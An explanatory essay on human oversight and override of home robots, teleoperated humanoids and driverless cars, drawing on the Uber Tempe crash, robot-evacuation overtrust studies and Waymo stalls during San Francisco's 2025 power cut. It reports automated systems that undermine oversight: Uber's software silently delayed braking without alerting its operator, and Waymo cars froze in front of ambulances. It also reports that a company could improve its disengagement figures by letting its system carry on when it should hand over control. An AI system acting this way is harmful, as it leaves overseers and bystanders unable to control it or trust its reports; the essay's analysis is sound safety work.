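The difference in ease of use was small enough to be due to chance, so the warnings didn't noticeably make the system harder to use. The other two differences were statistically significant. With warnings, 19 of the 20 people said the system had probably or definitely helped them understand interference, compared with 14 without them. On both questions, nobody gave a lower rating with warnings, but at least eleven people gave the same rating both times, so the improvement came from at most nine people.

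With the warnings, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.75 points among the eight participants who had programmed robots before and by 0.58 points among the other twelve. One likely reason the increases were similar is that the task required little technical skill. The warning showed two rules in everyday words, and both began with the same condition, such as the kettle being on.

The study was also too small to detect any but a very large difference between programmers and the other participants. With groups of eight and twelve, a standard calculation shows that the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, or roughly 1.4 points on this five-point question, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The non-programmers were not typical of the public either, since many participants had asked to interact with the robots in the house, and 17 of the 20 had met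 a robot before.

The ratings measure only how well people felt they understood, since nobody tested whether they could predict which rule would run. Even participants who had not yet seen a warning gave the system an average rating of 4.0 for helping them understand interference. They may have learned from watching the robot fail, or they may have rated the system generously because they had enjoyed using it.

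Koay and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It supports a larger trial, because people without programming experience could use the warnings and mostly found them helpful. The experiment can't show whether an owner would resolve a conflict correctly, or still read the warnings after six months. Koay and colleagues want studies in people's own homes, including with older adults and people with dementia. For them, the behaviour lost to a conflict might be a reminder to take medicine.

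The software also misses conflicts. It does not detect that a rule for the morning overlaps with one for the hour between ten and eleven. Its definitions leave out a conflict between the first two tasks in the experiment. If Ethel puts the kettle on and sits down to wait, one rule sends the robot to the kitchen and the other sends it to the sofa. Neither rule includes the other's condition, so the software gives no warning.

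Setting priorities would let Ethel's family decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The researchers left this option out of the teaching screen so that people could create behaviours without thinking like programmers. This made the robot easier to instruct, but it also removed the most direct way to resolve such conflicts.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Robotic foundation models could replace the teaching screen. These large models are trained on varied data and can adapt to many tasks and often to different robots. Many of them take a spoken or written instruction together with camera images and produce the robot's movements. The owner can ask the robot to put the dishes in the cupboard without specifying where each plate is, how to grip it or what to do if a cup is in the way.

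However, the owner can no longer look up what the robot will do. Koay and colleagues stored behaviours as rules so that people who weren't programmers could read and change them. A learned model has no rule that describes what happens when the kettle is on, and no conditions to compare for conflicts. The owner has to try things out, and learns only what the robot does in the situations they try. An update from the maker can then change behaviour the owner has already tested, much as fitting new fingers changes a cobot.

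Kube and colleagues assessed 324 of these models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and interaction with people. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers checked against those of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in one area and weak in others. According to Kube and colleagues, the abilities robots still need for more general work include following instructions dependably and operating safely under uncertainty. The assessment covered published models, and some may have failed a criterion because their developers had not reported on it.

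Ordinary language is also ambiguous. Someone who says "put that in the wash" may mean the shirt on the chair or the wool jumper underneath it. If the robot repeats the sentence, it confirms only that it heard the words. Pointing at the shirt and asking, "This one, at 40 degrees?" would be more useful. Koay and colleagues' review screen similarly displayed the complete rule before the user accepted it.

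Asking about every instruction would quickly become annoying, and people might start saying yes out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed P. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the robot has misunderstood, L is the cost of acting on the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. If a question takes five seconds and a mug in the wrong cupboard costs a minute of searching, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 8 percent. If a ruined jumper is as bad as losing an hour, it should ask when the chance is above 0.14 percent. The difficulty is estimating p, because a model that confidently picks the jumper won't ask.

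NEO, a humanoid home robot already on sale from the Californian company 1X, takes spoken instructions. It stands 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. In the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write that an owner can start chores such as folding laundry with a button or a simple spoken command. Software helps NEO recognise when someone is talking to it. The announcement describes no step for confirming an ambiguous command and gives no figures for how often NEO misunderstands commands.

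### How an untrained owner stops it

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026), in *Equanimity in HRI*, argue that anyone living with a robot needs a simple and reliable way to turn it off. Pepper, a humanoid, has an emergency button on its back just below the neck, so someone facing it has to reach around it. TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, has one on its base, so the user has to bend down beside its wheels, which may be impossible for an older owner. These positions make accidental presses less likely, but they are least convenient for someone already within the robot's reach.

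A person can give a voice command without reaching for anything, and a visitor might try one without being told. But Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that voice interfaces are often unreliable, and a shout over a vacuum cleaner is harder to recognise than a calm request in a quiet room. An app works from anywhere if the phone is at hand. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, so it can cover seven metres if its owner needs five seconds to find the phone, unlock it and open the right screen.

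According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, NEO's hands can move at 8 metres per second. At that speed, a hand covers half a metre in about 0.06 seconds, roughly a sixth of the time Fukaya's most alert subjects needed to stop a robot. No button would help against movements that fast, so protection has to come from the machine itself. 1X lists a soft body, covered joints and tendon drives with little inertia, meaning that the moving parts are light and easy to stop or push back.

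Those features make the robot safer, but what it carries can still make the application dangerous, as with the cobot and the knife. A soft humanoid carrying a pan of boiling water can scald someone without touching them. 1X deals with this partly by restricting what NEO does. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The company also blocks cooking at first.

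Having more than one stop control can confuse users. Rainbow Robotics, a Korean maker, puts a button on the rear of its RBQ legged robot that makes the joints resist movement while the robot settles to the ground. The company's *Emergency stop procedures* warns that the emergency button in the app instead cuts power to all the motors, after which the robot may slide or fall on a slope. A trained user can learn the difference, but someone in a hurry will probably press whichever button is closer.

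Rainbow Robotics advises users of another of its robots, which has both a stop button and a remote stop, to keep the stop within reach during first tests. Users should also check that the stop works before driving the robot or letting it navigate, according to the company's *E‑Stop Basics*. The same advice would suit a household, where everyone could practise stopping the robot before its first chore.

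1X's product page describes voice control, an app, and lights around NEO's ears that show its battery level and attention. It does not mention a stop button or a spoken stop command. The owner's manual may cover these, but a babysitter is unlikely to have read it.

### When a company employee drives the robot

For chores that NEO can't do alone, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it from the United States through a virtual-reality headset. The employee can see and hear through the robot, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news report, the owner must let the employee in by voice or phone before the session can begin, and the lights around the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and to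 let owners mark rooms as off limits.

These sessions may be an important part of the product at first. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in 2025, a person with a headset controlled everything the robot did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even so, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania. When OODA Loop published *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X planned its first home deliveries for 2026 but had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous.

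A remote driver can recognise that a child is about to run past, or that an owner's instruction makes no sense. In that respect, the robot may respond to people's reasons better under human control than on its own. But the driver has only the robot's view of the room and may not see a toddler behind it. Any delay in the connection also adds to the driver's reaction time. If the round trip takes 0.3 seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second travels 42 centimetres before the driver's response takes effect, even if the driver reacts instantly.

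The connection can also fail. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator apparently disconnected. A home robot must therefore be able to reach a safe state without its operator, even if it is holding a glass or standing at the top of the stairs.

As with a factory robot's single point of control, only one person should be able to drive the robot at a time, but anyone nearby should be able to stop it, even while someone else is driving. The product page gives no rule for what happens if the owner says stop while a 1X employee is moving the arms. Under Stefanakos and colleagues' requirement that nothing may bypass a stop request, the robot would have to stop.

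The coloured lights help only people who know what they mean, and most people in Schreiter and colleagues' study failed to recognise even a turn signal. A visitor who doesn't know NEO's colours might undress in front of the robot while a stranger is watching through its cameras. They might also assume a person is watching when the robot is acting alone, and expect it to notice if they trip.

Owners can control NEO themselves from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset, so the person at home may be a partner or child who never agreed to the session. Børnich calls the exchange of household data for a better robot a "social contract", according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, but only the buyer has accepted it.

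### The unfinished standard for home robots

The main international safety standard for such robots is ISO 13482. The current edition covers personal care robots (ISO, 2014), and the revision will cover service robots used in homes and businesses. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the revision in 2024, and ISO registered the final version for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as in the approval phase.

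ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the earlier draft, has clauses on stopping, restarting, showing the robot's status and making people aware that a robot is nearby. Other clauses cover unauthorised use and robots with several control devices, both of which matter when an owner and a company employee can drive the same machine. It adds requirements for cybersecurity and data privacy. Robot vacuum cleaners and mowers fall under other standards.

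The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour, so the draft, read literally, might exclude it. 1X could presumably avoid the problem by limiting the robot's speed indoors.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the revision does not deal properly with how people and robots adapt to each other. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what a person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next. For example, if an older man stops to let the robot pass, the robot may stop for him, and both may then set off at once. Both have behaved cautiously, and a test of the robot alone would find nothing wrong. Lee says that the standard recognises such hazards but sets no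 binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement.

The 2024 draft has a section on verification and validation for most individual hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. It also gives examples of how to evaluate braking distance and robots that ride in lifts. The criticism is therefore too broad if it means that the revision contains no tests. Governments normally handle enforcement, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Lee's narrower point still matters, because checking hazards one at a time can miss those that develop as a person and a robot respond to each other.

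Such tests are possible, since Goyal and colleagues have measured how early a person and a robot settled on which side to pass in a corridor. To turn this measurement into a safety test, someone would have to decide who should walk the corridor and how early the two must settle on a side. Lee asks whose gait should set the baseline, and says the groups writing the standard do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users.

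A footnote in ISO's draft acknowledges part of this problem. It refers designers to existing standards for the distance between people and dangerous machinery, with an instruction to consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". If they don't, the designer has to find better ones. In April 2026, ISO was also working on a general standard for industrial and service robots. Its scope describes service robots as suitable for use with people of "any age or ability".

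## People who trusted the robot too much

A stop button helps only if someone sees a reason to press it, and a person who overtrusts a robot may not. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It is hard to spot while all goes well, because people follow reliable and unreliable robots in the same way. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology therefore gave people good reason to doubt a guide robot and then staged a fire.

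### A guide robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after it had guided them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them students, did not know what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

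While the volunteers were reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had entered the building through a different door, with exit signs over it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 took part in smaller follow-ups. Research & Development World reports the totals for all 42, and Gizmodo Australia describes what happened when the robot pointed into a dark room with furniture across the doorway. The figures for the robot that had broken down can be worked out by subtraction.

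| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided half of them well and half badly, then pointed to the back exit | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down before the alarm, as an experimenter told them | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed into a dark, obstructed room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved untrustworthy. When the researchers asked participants why they had followed the robot, several mentioned its lit sign, which made it look official. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure once people felt short of time. Two of the six people the robot directed to the dark room squeezed past a couch to go in, but all six said afterwards that they would not trust it again.

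### Was it overtrust?

Following the robot may have been sensible. The corridor was full of smoke, the back exit was real, and a robot built for evacuations might well have had information about where the fire was. Getting lost on the way to a conference room is only weak evidence that a robot can't find the fire exits. The dark room is a better test because it was plainly a bad way out, but only two of the six people went in. The main experiment was also small, with only 13 participants who had seen the robot perform badly, so its results are consistent with as many as one person in five refusing to follow such a robot.

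The volunteers may also have trusted the university more than the robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Volunteers who assume that no university would put them in real danger have little to lose by following the robot.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a larger physical study. A smoke alarm went off without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent followed it. The first result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of a small sample, but these people were still in an experiment. Following a robot also counts as overtrust only if the robot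 deserves less trust than people give it.

People are much harder to lead in simulations. Wagner reports an online experiment in which a simulated robot either led people all the way to an exit or pointed them towards the next robot. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake earlier, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed a robot that pointed |
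|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Here an earlier mistake did make people warier, and the crowd had an even larger effect. People may be more willing to obey when the smoke is real, or they may find it easier to refuse on a screen. Wagner says his laboratory has had mixed results when trying to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. A real fire in a busy building would also have a crowd, so the 2016 finding applies best to someone alone with a robot.

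### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

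| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and expects her to stand still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
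| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, soon expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; too late to steer around; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
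| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. Its predictions relied partly on an object's previous positions, which it discarded whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing.

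Uber had designed the one-second delay to deal with false alarms. If a hazard required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If braking within its limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the car braked. If not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though braking hard could have softened the impact. The software gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator, who was the main safeguard during that second, had no way of knowing it had started.

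During that second, the car covered about 19 of the last 22 metres. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped it just in time, or at least made the impact much slower. But removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 50 kilometres per hour or more.

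An attentive operator would have had more time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg, who was entering the next lane under working street lights. A full stop took 2.1 seconds. The NTSB subtracts this from the 3.9 seconds and concludes that a driver who braked hard within about 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. This estimate is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at full speed in the same time, so the real margin was about a second longer. The operator looked up about a second before impact. In Fukaya's experiment, people who had been reading took 0.92 seconds just to press a stop button.

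### The operator, the job and the company

The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, though its investigations do not assign legal blame. She had completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not.

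The job had become harder to do well a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet then made the notes so easy to enter that Uber gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars but removed a safeguard. The operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she was watching television. Fortune (2019) reports that General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people.

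Operators had to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and could drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its automatic brakes working. The car avoided her in 17, often because braking delayed it just long enough for her to get past, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

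Uber had a camera facing the driver's seat in every car, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It used motorised dummies to train operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not account for them.

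A fair objection to blaming the design of the job is that the operator chose to start a television show. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning people monitor a machine less carefully once it has proved reliable. But it analysed her glances only on the night of the crash, so it cannot show whether her attention had faded over the 73 times she had completed the route or had been poor from the start. The 18 other operators are better evidence against the design of the job, because even if Uber could blame each of them individually, it had no reason to expect the next operator to be different.

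### Why nobody uses the override

The NTSB cites decades of research on supervision that consistently shows people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies equally to a driver's seat. In a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote: "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem."

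A little arithmetic shows how this can cancel out technical progress. If f is the number of failures per kilometre that need a person to step in, and m is the share of them that the person misses, then

crashes per kilometre = f × m

Suppose a test car fails once every 1,000 kilometres and crashes unless its operator intervenes. If she misses 1 percent of the failures, the car crashes once every 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, but the operator, who now waits 10,000 kilometres between failures, misses 10 percent of them. The crash rate stays the same, and if she misses more than 10 percent, the more reliable car crashes more often. These figures are invented, but an operator who looks down a third of the time could easily miss that many failures.

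Long reliable service cannot explain what happened in the smoke, since those volunteers had known the robot for only a few minutes and half had seen it perform badly. They seem to have assumed it was knowledgeable because of its sign and apparent job. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) nevertheless discusses emergencies and self-driving cars together. In both cases, people had a working override that was easy to use. The volunteers had a marked exit and the operator had a brake pedal, but they relied on the machine to determine whether anything was wrong.

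### Watching the operator

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited shifts at the wheel to four hours, with a required break after two. The NTSB says these changes begin to address the problem, but gives no figures on whether operators watched the road more.

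How much the chime would have helped in Tempe depends on its delay. The operator's last long glance began about six seconds before impact. A chime two seconds into the glance would have sounded four seconds before impact, roughly when the car came out of the curve. A chime after four seconds would have left her two seconds, and she would have had to see Herzberg and brake hard within about one second. The report to the supervisor might have helped more, because it could have revealed her habit weeks earlier.

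A camera also checks only where someone's eyes are pointing, and a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

### Showing doubt

A robot could instead tell people how far to trust it, but the evidence for this approach is discouraging. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, whether its transparency was low or high. The researchers suggest that accepting a machine's answer takes less effort than questioning it. Siding with the robot is not always a mistake, since people's memories are often wrong.

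Other messages make people trust a robot more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself when the crowd was going a different way. In another simulated evacuation, with 319 participants, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) found that a robot could win back trust after a mistake by apologising or promising to do better. This worked when the robot waited until it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. Apologies and promises do not make a robot more reliable, so a maker could use them to encourage trust that its robot does not deserve.

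Lowering trust at the right moment is the harder problem, because someone in a smoky corridor cannot weigh up a percentage. Penn State's *CAREER* project, whose title begins "No Time to Explain", aims to develop evacuation robots that actively prevent overtrust.

### Asking a person to take over

The Tempe trip offers some evidence that a request for help can work. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system sounded an alert because it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, even though her phone was streaming the show. The alert allowed her to respond even if she had not been watching the road.

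The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a three-second response. By then, it had been changing its classification of Herzberg for four seconds. A system that treated such changes as a sign of uncertainty could have slowed the car or sounded an alert much sooner. But it would also have reacted to many harmless objects, and operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them, as the Therac-25's operators did.

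*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned robot for firefighters that would work this way. The robot would continually estimate its chance of success, for example from the probability of a collision, and would advise or trigger a switch to remote control when that estimate fell too low. It would also show the operator an explanation. The main experiments had not yet been done. Like the car, the robot could request help only with problems it detected.

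Developers also have a reason to make robots ask for help less often. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) measure autonomy partly by how much human help a robot needs. They note that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding necessary help can make the robot less safe. Regulation can give developers another reason. California required companies to report how often their test systems disengaged, and critics cited by the NTSB warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the system carry on when it should hand over control.

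### Taking the person out of the loop

When a hazard leaves only 1.2 seconds to react, only an automatic response is fast enough. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking active, removed the one-second delay and let braking increase four times as quickly. The software also stopped discarding an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults that killed her, but a company's simulation of a crash it has already studied provides little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour.

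These changes left a person in the driver's seat as a second safeguard. Removing that person would stop a company from relying on someone who isn't paying attention. But it would also remove the one occupant who might recognise a woman with a bicycle when the software does not, and anyone who needed to stop or move the car would have to do it from the street or a distant office.

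## Driverless taxis and the emergency crews who have to move them

Uber's test car in Tempe had an employee on board who could brake, but a driverless taxi carries only passengers and is often empty. If it stops in front of a fire engine, the police officers, firefighters and paramedics who most need to control it are bystanders who don't work for the company that runs it and may never have sat in one. They rarely need an emergency stop, because the car has usually stopped already and they need to move it.

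### Why the cars stopped in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost power after a fire at an electrical substation, and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

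Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

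A small shortage of support staff is enough to cause a long queue of stopped cars. Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, its executives told a city hearing in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. As an invented example, suppose the cars in San Francisco sent 13 requests a minute, and 20 staff each needed two minutes to answer one. They would clear ten requests a minute, so the backlog would grow by three a minute. After 20 minutes, 60 cars would be standing still, and the last of them would wait another six minutes. CBS News puts the actual number of reported cases of cars stopped in intersections at 63.

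The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their system treats every car as a separate case. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he suggested that a badly managed queue could cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

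CBS News instead reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Both explanations could be true of different cars, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed the state for requiring one. This criticism seems unfair, at least under the state's current rules, which also require companies to describe what a car can do if its connection fails.

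### Nearly an hour on hold

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo told a newspaper that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear. She added that her staff had cleared them before 7 p.m. and apologised that nobody had told him.

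Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified in March that one of her staff had called Waymo and spent nearly an hour on hold, Futurism reports. At four or more intersections, police officers had to clear stalled cars by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said that stalled cars had also hindered emergency vehicles heading for the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. Two months earlier, a lawyer for the company had refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

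The hour on hold matters more than the number of cars. The power cut left the cars waiting for Waymo's staff and also forced the city's emergency managers to turn to Waymo for help. An override that depends on a company's staff is therefore likely to be slowest when the most people need it.

### Austin and Dallas

On 1 March 2026, the day before that hearing, a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin, Texas, in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Futurism reports that the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a police officer then drove the car away, which took a few minutes. Emergency crews have complained that the cars freeze and do not respond to hand signals.

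Body-camera video shows that after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

Waymo responded to the complaints in San Francisco by saying that emergency crews had asked for a way to move its cars by hand. A spokesperson said the company wanted to limit this feature's use as much as possible and preferred the cars to leave the lane on their own. That is a reasonable answer to who should move a stopped car, but it does not explain why a car would stop in front of an ambulance.

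These incidents are little evidence of how often driverless taxis block emergency crews. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, and human drivers block ambulances too. But a human driver who hears a siren behind them and a shout from the pavement can usually move without further help.

### From a hand signal to a tow truck

Emergency crews have six ways to deal with a driverless taxi. The table draws on Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for its Jaguar cars, and on the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's regulation for driverless cars in public service.

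| Means | Who can use it | What they need to know | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, sirens and lights | Police and other emergency crews | Ordinary traffic signals | Seconds, if the car recognises them |
| Voice link | Emergency crews | The hotline number or call button, and the car's number plate or location | Up to 30 seconds for an answer in California |
| Remote assistance | Trained company staff, at the crew's request | What the crew wants the car to do | No fixed limit |
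| Driving by hand | Crew members whom the company authorises | How to get authorisation and check that the car is in manual mode | No fixed limit; a few minutes in Austin |
| Towing | A recovery crew, preferably with a flatbed truck | How to release the transmission lock | Until a truck arrives and loads the car |
| Clearing an area | Local emergency officials who have arranged it in advance | How to send the electronic message | Up to two minutes for the company to order its cars out |

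**Gestures and signals** need the least preparation. Waymo designs its cars to recognise emergency vehicles and crews by their appearance, sirens and lights, and to follow the instructions that police officers usually give. If a police car flashes its lights behind a taxi, the taxi should pull over somewhere safe and stay there. The method fails when the car does not recognise what it sees. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) told developers that driverless cars had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

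Crews can call Waymo on a free hotline, which they can also reach by scanning a code on the car's front side windows. Waymo asks callers to identify themselves, their agency and the car. Someone inside the car can press any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which start a call to the car but, despite their name, do not hand over control. If the doors are locked, the crew can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely. In an urgent case, the crew can break a window.

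**Remote assistance** makes the work the company's responsibility. Under California DMV rules, remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. They need a driving licence and training for each type of request. The company must explain how it decides how many staff to have on duty, but the rules set no minimum. Smith also warns that the driving system may reject what the remote assistant recommends.

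To drive a Waymo taxi manually, an officer contacts the company, asks for manual mode, follows the instructions and proves their identity if asked. Until Waymo authorises the change, the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not work. The procedure includes no direct confirmation that the change has succeeded, so the officer has to check by trying to change gear or turn the car on or off. Culver City Police Department (2024) taught its officers much the same procedure.

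Stopping the car from driving off is far simpler, because it will not drive itself while any door is open. An officer who has forgotten the rest of the guide can still keep the car from driving itself by leaving a door open.

Towing is slow and easy to get wrong. Waymo recommends a flatbed truck, because towing the car with its wheels on the road can seriously damage it. The key has to stay inside and the electrical system has to be on. In an emergency, crews who cannot reach Waymo may move the car by any appropriate means, though Waymo warns that this will probably damage the sensors.

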